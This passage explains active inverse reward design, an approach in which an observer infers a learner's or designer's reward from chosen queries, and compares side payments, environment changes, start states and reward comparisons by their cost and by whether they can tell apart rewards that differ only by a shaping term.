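This gradient has the same structure as the one for side payments, with a planner in place of the learner. The term that is difficult to compute is $\partial u_j/\partial v$, the effect of a fixed weight on the planner's behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues plan by soft value iteration, which applies the soft value equation a fixed number of times. Every step is smooth, so software can differentiate through the whole computation.

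The gradient search often got stuck in local maxima, but starting it from the best of several random choices of $v$ improved the results considerably. Even the settings that needed the most computation took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor. Random search alone also worked reasonably well.

They tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and walking around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five answers, repeated small questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the observer chose the questions at random. Choosing the questions actively improved the results substantially, especially in later rounds, when a random question was unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remained.

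The questions can be simpler than the reward they reveal. In one test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, but the designer chose only between weighted sums of features. The observer could still infer the interactions because each answer was evidence about which behaviour was better. An observer that wrongly assumed the true reward was a weighted sum became confident and then performed badly in new environments.

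The simulated designers made errors exactly as the model predicts, with a known $\beta$, and answered large questions as reliably as small ones. A real designer may misjudge what behaviour a reward will produce, especially when two candidates differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues suggest testing this in studies with people.

### What each method costs and separates

Comparing types 1 and 3 at the fork is a useful test because their rewards differ only by a shaping term. The table assumes that both types are soft-optimal, plan fully and value any given payment equally.

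| What the observer chooses | Main cost | Can it separate types 1 and 3? | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side payments | The reward on offer | No | A response to a changed reward |
| How the environment works | Building it, and planning in it for many rewards | Yes | Ordinary behaviour in a new place |
| Where the learner starts | Putting the learner there | No | Ordinary behaviour in a situation it may rarely meet |
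| Candidate rewards to compare | The designer's attention | Not within one environment | A judgement about behaviour |

Choosing the start can't separate the two types because they share a policy, and a different start only reveals more of it. Questions about rewards fail for a similar reason. If the designer judges each candidate by its total true reward, shaping adds the same amount to every total, so the answers don't change. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: the observer can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. They propose changing the environment so that the feature appears.

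The methods also differ in how closely the observed behaviour matches what the learner would do unprompted. A learner in a new maze pursues its usual goal, so the observer doesn't need to subtract a payment or know how the learner values it. But the learner must understand the new maze. If it takes a poor route because it hasn't noticed a wall, the observer may mistake the error for a preference. An observer who asks people for a judgement instead has to trust that they would choose for themselves the way they say they would.

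Goal recognition design avoids part of this problem because the changed map stays in use, so the observer only has to recognise goals on that map and doesn't have to predict what people would have done on the old one. However, people have to take any detours the change creates for as long as it remains. The airport barrier is an unusually good case because it adds no steps to passengers' routes.
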